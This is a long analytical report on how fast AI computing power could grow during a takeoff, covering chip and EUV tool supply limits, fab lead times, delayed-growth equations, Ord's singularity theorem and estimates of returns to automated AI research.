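The four designers' spending on logic wafers rose about 2.3-fold, from $3.1 billion in 2024 to $7 billion in 2025. Epoch AI assumes nearly constant wafer prices, so the number of wafers grew at about the same rate. The table converts each route into months of growth at that pace. A route that doubled output would supply about ten months of growth.

| Route | Gain in AI chips | Months of growth |
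|---|---|---|
| AI's share of 3 nm output rises from 60 to 86 percent | 43 percent | About 5 |
| TSMC repeats the 3 nm increase of early 2026 | 20 to 31 percent | About 3 to 4 |
| Upgrades to EUV tools (assumed gain) | 10 percent | Between 1 and 2 |
| Packaging expansion expected during 2026 | 43 percent | About 5 |

The three logic routes together would roughly double the number of 3-nanometre wafers for AI, enough for nine to eleven months of growth. Every processor also needs packaging, so extra packaging capacity does not add to that total. Without further expansion, packaging lines would reach capacity after about five months, and a continuing shortage of HBM could stop growth sooner. These figures count only wafers, and AI companies' computing power could keep growing for longer as improved chip designs provide more of it per wafer.

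SemiAnalysis projects that by the end of 2027, AI companies will have taken most of the 3-nanometre wafers they can get from other buyers. New fabs should give some relief by then, since TSMC plans to start production at two more 3-nanometre fabs during 2027 and expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double that year. Phone makers buy many of the 2-nanometre wafers, so AI companies could later take some of those too.

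How many more AI chips existing factories could make depends on when a takeoff begins. At the start of 2025, AI used so few advanced wafers that chipmakers could have switched many more to AI in a sudden surge of demand, provided memory and packaging kept pace. If AI already takes 86 percent of 3-nanometre output when a takeoff begins, developers will depend much more on fabs that chipmakers ordered years earlier.

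## How far AI could shorten the wait

If AI already takes most leading-edge wafers when a takeoff begins, further growth in chip output has to come from new fabs, which take three to five years by Wei's rule of thumb. Advanced AI might get them running sooner. How much sooner depends on how much of that time is desk work, which AI could do quickly, rather than pouring concrete, assembling machines and waiting for wafers.

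### Desk work and physical time

Suppose a fab takes four years and the builders and machines spend one of those years waiting for desk work. If AI does the desk work ten times faster, the project saves about 11 months. The other three years remain unless AI also changes how people do the physical work.

| Stage | What faster thinking could shorten | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | Choosing a plot, environmental studies, applications | Public notice periods, committee meetings, buying out landowners |
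| Building | Drawings, construction schedules, orders for materials | Concrete, steelwork, bad weather, steps that must follow one another |
| Tools | Floor plans, orders, finding faults during installation | Assembling, shipping, reassembling and testing the machines |
| Qualification and ramp | Analysing defects, choosing the next settings to try | Running wafers through the line, about 16 weeks each time |

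Concrete often needs about a month to reach full strength. Engineers run new machines for weeks or months, a process called burn-in, to expose faults that appear only with time. Intel says that one of ASML's High-NA machines arrives in 250 crates and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble on site, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. The standard EUV tools that TSMC uses are smaller.

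The ramp mixes analysis and wafer processing most closely. Engineers change some settings, run wafers, look for defects and change the settings again. If each round took 16 weeks of processing and four of analysis, instant analysis would shorten it by one fifth. An AI that chose experiments well enough to halve the number of rounds would save far more. Fabs can also overlap rounds, because they start new wafers all the time.

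The gap between Exyte's American and Taiwanese building times suggests that experience makes a large difference to construction speed. An AI that passed Taiwanese know-how to American builders might close part of that gap. It would save much less time in Taiwan, where builders already have that know-how.

### A fab engineer's sceptical estimate

An engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States estimated how much faster chip capacity would grow if AI could suddenly do all digital office work at ten times human speed. The engineer assumes that AI would make growth 20 to 30 percent faster. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, projects that capacity for chips at 7 nanometres or finer will grow 14 percent a year, and AI would raise that to between 16.8 and 18.2 percent over the next two to three years. Growth for chipmaking as a whole would rise from 7 percent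 to between 8.4 and 9.1 percent.

If advanced capacity grew 14 percent a year, it would be 48 percent larger after three years. With AI it would be 59 to 65 percent larger, which is only 8 to 11 percent more capacity than without AI.

The engineer expects AI to help a great deal with office work, including planning factories, analysing defects and training technicians. But thousands of process steps interact in ways nobody can fully simulate. A change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350, and some faults appear only when a fab runs a thousand wafers a day. Sensors may also miss the signal an AI would need. Engineers therefore have to run real wafers, and leading-edge fabs have historically taken one to two years to raise the share of working chips. ASML's suppliers would still need time to make more specialised parts, as would construction crews to build fabs.

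The engineer thinks humanoid robots would add little. Fabs already move and process wafers automatically, so people mostly maintain and repair the machines. A robot that fitted the wrong seal could cause enormous losses, and fabs would test robots for months before trusting them. Even perfectly reliable robots might raise output by less than one percent. The industry lacks technicians, but it can train beginners in 8 to 10 weeks and fully qualified technicians in two years.

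This argument is stronger for running a fab than for building one. Building a very large fab takes tens of millions of hours of labour, and robots working through the night might shorten construction considerably. The engineer mentions robots in construction only briefly.

The engineer is 70 to 80 percent confident about the existing bottlenecks but much less confident about what such an AI could do, and calls the 20 to 30 percent figure a guess. Chipmakers keep secret much of the information needed for a better estimate. The engineer also relied heavily on an AI model for research and writing, though with manual checks.

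One mistake got through those checks. The engineer gives ASML's output of EUV tools as about 65 a quarter in two places and about 65 a year in others. The yearly figure matches ASML's plan for 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company shipped only 44 standard EUV tools in 2025. ASML (2026) reports selling 86 new lithography machines of all kinds in the second quarter of 2026, most of them older types. The mistake probably does not affect the growth estimate, because the engineer did not calculate it from the number of tools.

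The time horizon matters more, because a fab ordered on the day the AI arrived would take three to five years to reach full output and could add little within two to three. Nearly all the early gain would come from fabs that already existed or were under construction. The estimate is therefore plausible for the first few years, but it is of little use for the fifth or the tenth, when fabs planned with AI would be running.

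The starting growth rate of 14 percent may also be too low. Dylan Patel estimated in March 2026 that chipmakers already owned 250 to 300 EUV tools. Under ASML's current plans, that fleet would grow by 22 to 28 percent a year until 2028, even without superhuman AI. The two rates are not directly comparable because memory makers take many of the tools and newer processes need more EUV exposures per wafer.

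### The case for much shorter delays

Davidson and colleagues expect AI that has improved through software to shorten the delays in chipmaking. It might, for example, find new techniques for building fabs.

How much AI could shorten the wait depends on how much software progress comes first. In the paper's rapid scenario, AI-driven software research raises effective compute by a factor of a million or more within months. The resulting AI then improves technology enough to cut the delays in chip research and production significantly, so hardware growth starts fast. In a second scenario, software progress slows after a thousandfold gain and hardware growth starts slowly. In a third, gradual scenario, AI at first improves no faster than it did between 2020 and 2024, partly because of the delays. The paper presents all three as fairly plausible, with much shorter lead times as only one of several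 possible outcomes.

Davidson and colleagues use fruit flies to show how short the delays could eventually become. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and each new fly has a brain, so living things can already double a kind of computing power that quickly. The researchers add that evolution probably did not find the fastest way to copy computing power, so machines designed for the purpose might do better.

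The flies do show that physics allows matter to organise itself into new information-processing systems within days, and that something able to copy itself can grow this fast without a four-year construction project.

But a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software, and Davidson and colleagues concede that general-purpose chips might take longer to make. Flies also eat food that other organisms make, whereas a chip industry must obtain very pure silicon, gases and thousands of machine parts. Larger and more complex organisms usually reproduce more slowly than flies, and a chip industry is more like an ecosystem than a single insect.

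The analogy also leaves out how long it would take to invent a self-copying factory, or a way to grow computers, and then build the first one with existing machines. It is evidence about the long-run limit, while the engineer's estimate covers the first two to three years, so both could be right.

Studies of ordinary industry give less extreme figures. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses data on American industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* puts the doubling time at four to eight months, after allowing for cheaper equipment that wears out sooner and for production methods that use more labour. It also finds that construction delays matter more as growth speeds up.

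These estimates cover the whole economy, and fabs may be among its slowest parts. One participant in the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* suspected that leading-edge chip production would be the main bottleneck and that doubling it every year with current technology could be tricky, but doubted that this would prevent fast industrial growth. Another comment there distinguishes growth that starts from today's factories from growth in an economy already arranged to expand quickly. The estimate describes the second kind.

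The number of EUV tools shows roughly how far apart those two starting points are. By Patel's figures, chipmakers will own roughly 315 to 365 tools at the end of 2026. To double the fleet in 2027, ASML would have to deliver about four times the 85 it plans to make. Chipmakers could need fewer new tools if each tool printed more wafers or each wafer provided more computing power.

### Could ASML make 200 EUV tools a year?

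The Samsung engineer names several developments that would justify a higher estimate. AI might predict what share of chips will work without trial wafers, or find a way to print fine circuits without EUV. It might also help ASML go from making about 65 EUV tools a year to more than 200 within two years, which would suggest that manufacturing limits are mostly organisational.

ASML's plans fall well short of 200 tools in 2028. Even if it carries out the increase it is still studying for that year, it will make only about 110. Reaching 200 would take growth of about 75 percent a year, and at its planned 30 percent a year, ASML would not pass 200 until 2031. The company is looking for ways to make more than 110 in 2028 but has not announced a new target.

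The next version of the standard tool, due in early 2027, will print up to 260 wafers an hour instead of 230. If all the tools delivered in 2028 were of that type, 110 of them would do the work of about 124 current ones.

No superhuman AI is helping ASML yet, so the shortfall does not show what such an AI could achieve. ASML's methods for speeding up are more informative. The engineer lists assembling, testing and calibrating EUV tools among the steps that AI could not speed up much, yet ASML is cutting its own assembly and testing time by more than a quarter. TNW reports that it is doing so by testing less and converting cleanroom space from research to production. The time being cut was therefore not a physical minimum. However, ASML is losing research space that it might need for its next machines.

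Expanding the supply chain behind ASML is harder. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT is the only supplier of the mirrors and other optics in ASML's tools, and it can build the complete optical columns at only two sites. ASML's 2025 annual report lists Zeiss's capacity as a limit on ASML's output. Zeiss broke ground on an expansion in 2022 and opened the first building four years later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026). More floor space also doesn't shorten the work on each mirror, and the largest mirrors take months to machine.

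ASML began a major expansion in Eindhoven in September 2026 and expects to finish the first phase in 2029, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026). An AI that arrived in 2027 would have to help ASML make more tools in existing buildings for about two years, or find a much faster way to construct new ones.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel predicted that ASML would make only a little over 100 EUV tools a year by 2030, even with a very aggressive expansion. Four months later, ASML was studying an output of 110 for 2028. Patel's reasons were that the work needs rare specialists, suppliers take a long time to expand, and many of them do not believe the AI companies' forecasts. Each company in the chain therefore prepares for somewhat less demand than its customers expect.

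AI companies could help overcome that disbelief without any new technology, by paying suppliers in advance. Patel puts the cost of the 3.5 EUV tools needed for a gigawatt of AI chips at $1.2 billion, against about $50 billion for the whole data centre, so buyers have a strong reason to pay. ASML already finances Zeiss this way. At the end of 2025 it had about €1.9 billion in loans outstanding to Zeiss and had paid €1.2 billion in advance for optics. Such funding can lead suppliers to decide sooner to expand, but training more specialists would still take time.

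### Three assumed lead times

The calculations below use a low, a middle and a high lead time, each measured from the decision to build a fab to its full output. These are assumptions, not forecasts from any source. The high case is four years, the midpoint of Wei's three-to-five-year range, with no help from AI.

| Stage | High: as today | Middle: AI does the desk work | Low: AI also transforms the physical work |
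|---|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | 8 months | 4 months | None, site ready |
| Building and first tools | 22 months | 17 months | 6.5 months |
| First wafers to full output | 18 months | 9 months | 5.5 months |
| **Total** | **4 years** | **2.5 years** | **1 year** |

In the middle case, AI halves the time for land and permits and cuts the time for construction and tools by about a quarter. It also gets the fab to full output after only two consecutive full rounds of wafers, followed by 8 weeks of packaging. The Samsung engineer would probably find this optimistic. If growth 20 to 30 percent faster meant that each fab was built that much faster, a four-year project would take 37 to 40 months.

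The low case is the time taken by the slowest steps when everything else happens in parallel. The engineer estimates that assembling an EUV tool and getting it working in a fab takes seven to nine months. ASML's faster schedule would cut that to 5.5 to 7.5 months. The first wafers then need 24 weeks to pass through the fab and packaging. To finish within a year, the chipmaker would need a prepared site, a building constructed while ASML assembled the tools, and spare parts in stock. The first full run of wafers would also have to work well enough for the fab to go straight to full output, which no leading-edge fab does today.

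A lead time below one year would require faster toolmaking or a different way of making chips. Projects can also take longer than the high case. If construction takes 38 months, Exyte's figure for the United States, a fab there would need more than four years even with a one-year ramp.

All three cases assume the chipmaker can get its tools on time. A company building a single fab might manage that by reserving them early, but if many companies tried to build at once, most would have to wait for ASML.

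## What a delay does to a growth feedback loop

The growth rate of the chip production loop depends on how much each round adds and how long a round takes. If AI and robots doubled the world's chip-making capacity in every round, but each round took four years, capacity would grow by 19 percent a year. A software loop that raised efficiency by only 20 percent a round, in three-month rounds, would raise it by 107 percent a year.

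After four years, chip-making capacity would have doubled once, while the software loop would have completed 16 rounds and raised efficiency about 18-fold. To keep up, chip-making capacity would have to grow about 18-fold in a single round.

### The delayed growth equation

Chipmakers don't order fabs in neat rounds. They place orders all the time, and each order turns into chips after a lead time. The simplest equation for this is

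C′(t) = g · C(t − T)

Here C(t) is the compute installed at time t, C′(t) is how fast it grows, and T is the lead time in years. The strength of the loop, g, is the amount of new compute that each existing unit causes people and machines to order per year. The chips that arrive today depend on the compute installed T years ago, when the chips were ordered.

Economists call such a lag time-to-build. According to the survey *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025), Jevons understood its importance in 1871, and Kydland and Prescott showed in 1982 how it can amplify technological shocks into business cycles.

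If compute grows at a steady rate s, it follows C(t) = C₀ · e^(st), where C₀ is the starting amount. Putting this into both sides of the equation gives s · C₀ · e^(st) = g · C₀ · e^(s(t − T)). Dividing both sides by C₀ · e^(st) leaves s = g · e^(−sT), or

s · e^(sT) = g

One can find the s that fits by trial and error, and growth over a full year is then e^s − 1. The table uses g = 1 a year, so without a delay each unit of compute would add compute at a rate of one unit a year.

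| Lead time T | Growth a year | Time to double | Growth a year if delays vary around the same average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 172 percent | 8 months | 172 percent |
| 1.5 years | 62 percent | 17 months | 73 percent |
| 3 years | 42 percent | 24 months | 54 percent |
| 5 years | 30 percent | 31 months | 43 percent |

With a three-year lead time, today's deliveries come from orders placed when the world had 35 percent as much compute as it has now. The growth rate s is therefore 35 percent of what it would be without a delay.

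Halving the lead time to 1.5 years raises annual growth from 42 to 62 percent, which is less than double. Deliveries come from more recent orders, but faster growth also makes past compute a smaller share of today's. At the new growth rate, compute 1.5 years ago was 48 percent of today's. The lead times of four, two and a half and one year assumed earlier would give annual growth of 35, 47 and 76 percent.

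In the same equation, a 1 percent increase in g raises s by 1/(1 + sT) percent, and a 1 percent cut in the lead time raises s by sT/(1 + sT) percent. The two effects are equal when sT is 1, which for g = 1 means a lead time of about 2.7 years. If the lead time is longer than that, shortening it raises s more than increasing g by the same percentage.

A delay slows strong feedback loops the most. If g were 10 a year, compute would grow about 22,000-fold in a year without a delay, but only 2.29-fold with a three-year lead time.

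Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar limit in a model of AI research. The delay in this model is the time an improvement takes to produce greater research ability in a successor system. A reproduction number, R, compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. A small extra gain in ability can amplify itself at a rate no higher than ln(R) divided by the delay, however much research the developer pays for. If R is 2, the gain can grow at most 16-fold a year with a three-month delay and at most 19 percent a year with a four-year delay.

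### What happens before growth settles

The rates in the table are for steady growth, which takes time to reach. Suppose compute has been growing at 42 percent a year with a three-year lead time, and better AI suddenly doubles the loop's strength. Orders double at once, but deliveries for the next three years come from orders already placed. Growth stays at 42 percent until the new chips arrive, then starts to move towards its new steady rate of 61 percent. In those three years, the software loop with three-month rounds would raise efficiency about ninefold.

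Deliveries may also come in waves. Krapivsky, Luck and Mallick (2011), in *On stochastic differential equations with random delay*, study the same equation with g set to 1 and note that for most starting conditions the solution oscillates before settling into exponential growth. A burst of fab orders would lead to a burst of deliveries one lead time later, and those chips would lead to further orders.

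The three physicists also consider a delay that changes slowly. The growth rate then depends on the current delay, so if AI gradually cut lead times from four years to one, annual growth would climb from 35 to 76 percent. If the delay kept growing in proportion to the time elapsed, growth would eventually become slower than any exponential. Chipmakers could face something like this for a while if the queue for EUV tools kept lengthening.

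In the equation, every order takes the same time. The last column of the table uses a different model, from *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments about AI and economic growth. In that model, investment adjusts gradually, so some of the new capacity arrives early and some late. Growth is faster than with a fixed delay of the same average length because some capacity starts contributing sooner.

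If the average delay equals 1/g, which is one year in the table, the growth rate s falls to about 62 percent of its value without a delay. The review concludes that economists can ignore a reduction of this size because other numbers in the model are much more uncertain. That is reasonable for the whole economy, but an average delay of three years would cut s to 43 percent of its value without a delay, and a delay of five years would cut it to 36 percent.

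Chip supply probably lies between the two models. Existing fabs can add some output early, but a new fab on an empty site produces nothing in its first year, however urgent the order.

### Ord's singularity theorem

In many models of self-improving AI, ability reaches infinity at a fixed date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Toby Ord (2026) works out how quickly the generation time must shrink for this to happen in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

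In the usual models, an AI's ability A grows at a rate proportional to A^r, where r measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress. If r is 1, A grows exponentially, and if r is greater than 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date. In these models, every improvement starts contributing to further progress immediately.

Ord instead treats progress as a series of rounds. Ability after the next round is A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n), where f(A) is the amount a system of ability A can add. If all rounds take the same time, no choice of f can produce a singularity, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

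Growth can still be enormous with a delay. Suppose ability starts at 1 and each round adds the square of the current ability. Ability then rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five rounds, about 3.3 million. The continuous version of this rule would reach infinity in the time one round takes. Five rounds would take 15 months if each lasted three months, and 20 years if each lasted four years.

Ord then lets the rounds vary in length. He calls the result a time-embedded difference equation, because each round has its own place in ordinary time. If T_n is the generation time of round n, the time when that round ends is the sum of all the generation times through T_n.

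His singularity theorem states that ability reaches infinity at a fixed date if and only if two conditions hold:

- **The Zeno condition:** the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. He names it after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many steps.
- **The boundlessness condition:** the gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

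Rounds that last 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet the Zeno condition, because infinitely many of them fit into one year. Rounds that last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also get shorter, but they don't meet the condition because their total length grows without limit.

Exceeding one condition does not make up for missing the other. In one of Ord's examples, the generation time shrinks as 1/n and each round multiplies ability by 2^A. Ability grows extremely fast, but there is no singularity. In another, the generation time shrinks slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and round n adds only 1/n to ability. This produces a singularity even though the gains keep shrinking.

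The generation time differs from the doubling time, which also depends on how much each round adds. In the example with squares, the fifth round contains nearly 11 doublings, so the doubling time falls quickly while the generation time stays the same. An observer who saw only the falling doubling time might wrongly expect a singularity.

### A floor on the generation time

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops, such as redesigning the software around a finished model, take seconds, but he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. Developing better training methods takes months, and he estimates that designing a successor to EUV lithography takes decades.

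Any minimum round length, however short, rules out a singularity, because growth can be no faster than if every round took that long. Suppose the first round of the chip production loop takes four years, each later round takes half as long as the one before, and each round doubles capacity. With no minimum, capacity would reach infinity after eight years. If no round could take less than one year, the first four rounds would last four, two, one and one years, so capacity would be 16 times its starting level after eight years and would then double every year.

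That example adds a fixed percentage in each round, so growth becomes exponential once the rounds stop getting shorter. If each round added a fixed amount, growth would become linear. If the percentage gain kept rising, growth would remain faster than exponential, as in the example with squares.

Ord thinks a fixed percentage is quite plausible and uses it to sketch four phases of an intelligence explosion:

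| Phase | What drives progress | Shape of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human researchers | Exponential, at human speed |
| 1 | AI does more of the research and the rounds get shorter | Faster than exponential |
| 2 | Fully automated research with rounds near their minimum length | Exponential, at machine speed |
| 3 | Ability approaches a ceiling | Slowing towards a plateau |

The ceiling might come from the limits of silicon chips or current algorithms, or from a lack of training data. Even without a singularity, phase 2 could be dangerously fast. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of ordinary progress.

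*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a software loop with a deployment delay. In its model, the amount of research done today depends on the AI that existed one delay ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on today's AI.

The proof divides time into intervals as long as the delay. Growth during the first interval depends only on AI that existed before it began, so ability is still finite at the end of the interval. The same reasoning applies to each later interval, so ability never reaches infinity, however strong the feedback.

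Using illustrative values for the returns to research, they calculate that without a delay the software loop would reach infinity in about 17 months. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of ability would eventually double about every 6.4 months. At that rate, an AI that had improved tenfold would have improved a hundredfold after 6.4 months and ten-thousandfold after another 6.4 months. In the same model, a three-year delay would lengthen each step to 6.4 years.

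This result offers only limited reassurance. Even a one-day delay would prevent a singularity, but growth might look the same in practice as if there were one. For a government deciding how quickly it must act, the length of the delay matters much more than whether growth ever becomes infinite.

### The early models of Solomonoff and Moravec

Decades ago, computer scientists described hardware feedback loops that reach infinity, using equations without a delay. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) noted that the cost of computing halved about every four years and assumed that this pace depended on the number of computer scientists. Under this assumption, once AI systems matched the research capacity of the human computer science community, total capacity would double and costs would halve every two years.

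His model has two equations:

dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

In these equations, c is the size of the research community, including AI, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending on AI researchers. The constant A is set so that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing power every four years. If R is 1, a year's spending at constant prices buys AI researchers equal to the whole human community, and c reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending, it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, about 21.

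Ord gives a simpler version. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, researchers running on the new machines work twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year. The third takes half a year, and continuing this pattern gives infinitely many doublings in four years.

Because of fab lead times, faster thinking shortens only part of each doubling. Suppose that the first doubling takes two years, half for research and half for manufacturing, and that research time halves with each doubling while AI cannot speed up manufacturing. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, but never less than one year. After four years, two doublings are complete, instead of the infinitely many there would be if manufacturing time halved too.

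Solomonoff's own equations also assume no delay. Spending turns into working machines at once, and a discovery makes computers cheaper at once. He warned that infinities usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he did not expect a literal one. He thought the critical assumption was that costs would keep falling. Past progress had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits.

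Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, and that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. Under these assumptions, computer speed also grows to infinity. He thought the first assumption was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete.

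He therefore tried a weaker rule, in which the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. Total computing power then grows as the square of knowledge, and to his surprise there was still a singularity. When total power grew only in proportion to knowledge, progress was merely exponential. Under the squared rule, new computers appear as soon as the knowledge does, but in practice someone would have to build them.

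Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the exact border between growth that reaches infinity in finite time and growth that does not. If a quantity x starts at 1 and grows at a rate of x², it reaches infinity at time 1. At a rate of x^1.1, it does so at time 10, so this weaker feedback only postpones the singularity. At a rate of x · (1 + log x), x grows as an exponential of an exponential, with no singularity. In all three cases, x affects its own growth immediately. If the effect always came after a fixed delay, none of them would reach infinity in finite time, by the step-by-step argument that Li and colleagues use.

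### Limits of the models

The delayed growth equation describes recent years poorly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure of about 3.3-fold annual growth in AI chips. With a three-year lead time, that growth would require a g of about 43, meaning that each unit of compute would lead to orders for about 43 new units every year. The growth came from money outside the loop, wafers that once went into other products, and capacity that chipmakers had planned earlier. The equation fits better once AI companies have used up those sources.

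The equation also counts each order as a single delivery, though a fab keeps producing chips for years after it opens. It keeps the lead time fixed however many companies order at once, but in practice they would be queuing for the same EUV tools. It assumes that old chips never wear out and that g never falls as sites, power or skilled workers run short.

Ord lists further problems for any model of this kind. Researchers have no agreed measure of intelligence, and the same progress can look exponential on one scale and linear on another. Even a singularity in computing efficiency might not make an AI better than humans at everything. Researchers cannot tell from a few months of rising growth rates which curve an AI is following, because growth of 10, 20 and then 30 percent a month also fits a curve that never reaches infinity. Measuring the generation time would help, and Ord suggests requiring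 the leading AI companies to report theirs.

The most important simplification is to study one loop at a time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) models the software loop while holding compute roughly constant. Li and colleagues also limit their result to the fully delayed model and do not claim it holds if another part of the feedback works instantly.

Adding a second term to the delayed growth equation gives a rough picture of a fast and a slow loop running together:

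C′(t) = g₁ · C(t − T₁) + g₂ · C(t − T₂)

C now stands for effective compute, which both better software and new chips increase. Suppose both loops have a strength of 1 a year, the software loop has a delay of three months and the chip loop has a delay of three years. The software loop alone would raise effective compute by 126 percent a year, and the chip loop alone by 42 percent. Together they would raise it by 140 percent, so most of the growth comes from software as long as that loop keeps its strength.

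If the software loop stopped suddenly, growth would at first fall to about 7 percent a year, well below the chip loop's steady rate of 42 percent. The chips arriving then would have been ordered three years earlier, when effective compute was about 7 percent of its level at the stop. Deliveries would then rise quickly as later, larger orders arrived. Effective compute would roughly double over the next three years, and growth would eventually settle at the steady rate.

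## Whether software alone could drive the first phase

When a fast software loop and a slow chip loop run together, software supplies most of the growth for as long as its feedback stays strong. A fab ordered on the first day of a takeoff would take years to reach full output, so AI developers would at first have to get more out of the chips they already had. Researchers disagree about how much progress this could produce.

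The short feedback loop is only one reason to expect software to come first. AI companies can also automate their own research more easily than chip research, and they have already made considerable progress. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Alan Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures, which show that AI systems wrote more than 80 percent of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. By August, AI systems completed 26 percent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision.

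Existing chips could also run far more AI researchers than the thousands of people the leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In tests, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the estimate could be ten times too high or too low. It assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's models, and that OpenAI would use all this capacity for research instead of serving customers.

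### Returns to research

Extra researchers speed up progress, but each discovery also makes the next one harder to find. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with the equation

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is the return on adding labour, and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because better software provides more AI labour. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), which rises over time only if λ is larger than β.

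Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research, or r. It is the number of times software quality doubles each time research input doubles. If r is 1.2, twice the input produces 2.3 times the quality, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, twice the input produces only 1.7 times the quality, and progress slows down even though AI does all the work.

Davidson and colleagues rely on Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's estimate that r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 percent ranges for two of the three fields extend well below 1. Ho and Whitfill also warn that the data on research inputs and outputs are poor. For example, they measure labour by counting the people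 who published papers in a field.

The estimates may also be too high for a takeoff on existing chips. Computing power grew quickly in the years the data cover, and some algorithms work well only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. Crediting the whole gain to researchers therefore overstates what they could achieve without more chips. Most estimates also err in the other direction by leaving out improvements that developers make after the main training run.

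Chan and colleagues use the average values from Ho and Whitfill, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which make r about 1.39. They start from the recent pace, at which software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as today. The table applies the same method to other values of r, keeping β at 1.01.

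| Returns to research | Software gain after one year | Software gain after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5-fold | 18-fold |
| 1 | 6-fold | 40-fold |
| 1.2 | 8-fold | 370-fold |
| 1.39 | 13-fold | The equation reaches infinity after 19 months |

The gains differ by less than a factor of three in the first year but are far apart by the end of the second, so early growth would be weak evidence of which case the world was in.

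The calculation probably starts too slowly, because the arrival of millions of AI researchers should bring a jump in speed. It also ends too fast, because in Chan and colleagues' worked example the ninth doubling takes about 16 days, while training a leading model from scratch takes about three months. Developers could keep to that schedule only by improving finished models or by training much faster.

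### The odds and limits of each loop

Davidson and colleagues give rough odds for each loop that progress would accelerate once AI had fully automated it. The odds leave out human obstacles such as regulation or war.

| Loop | Odds on its own | Odds together with the faster loops | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 50 percent | About 50 percent | A trillion-fold |
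| Chip technology | About 65 percent | About 75 percent | A further million-fold |
| Chip production | About 80 percent | About 90 percent | A further 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

The loop with the longest delay, physical production, is the most likely to accelerate, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and fabs, and better robots would add to that. Chip technology also has a strong record. According to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011 while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold, or nearly five doublings of output for each doubling of input. Research labour alone would achieve less, because the investment also paid for equipment.

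The 50 percent for software is a cautious reading of the authors' view. They call acceleration more likely than not in their summary, but they put the odds at about even in their tables.

The trillion-fold figure is the product of two estimates. Davidson and colleagues assume that developers will need 10^29 calculations to train the first AI that matches top human experts, whereas a person learns with about 10^24, so matching the brain's efficiency would save a factor of 100,000. They guess that software could improve another ten million-fold beyond the brain. If abilities keep rising with effective compute as they have so far, a trillion-fold gain would equal about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Better chip technology would add about two more jumps, and chip production at least two.

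The estimate of efficiency gains beyond the brain is the weakest number in the table. In the discussion of Davidson and Houlden (2025), *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of the two said it came from asking various people to guess how much further efficiency could go. The same author called the estimates especially speculative and accepted that the true range was much wider than their simulation allowed.

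The limit on software improvement affects how fast progress becomes as well as how far it goes. With r at 1.2, software would have to improve about 90,000-fold before progress ran ten times as fast as at the start. If developers ran out of improvements after a thousandfold gain, the pace would have risen only fourfold. According to 80,000 Hours, Davidson thought in March 2025 that the software loop would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one year, and might compress as many as ten. Effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year, so three years of progress is a thousandfold gain.

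### The objection that experiments need chips

All of these estimates treat research as depending only on labour, but testing ideas also takes computing power. If experiments and researchers are complements, as taxis and drivers are, a developer that added millions of AI researchers without adding chips would soon have most of them waiting to run experiments. If they are substitutes, clever researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by choosing and designing them better.

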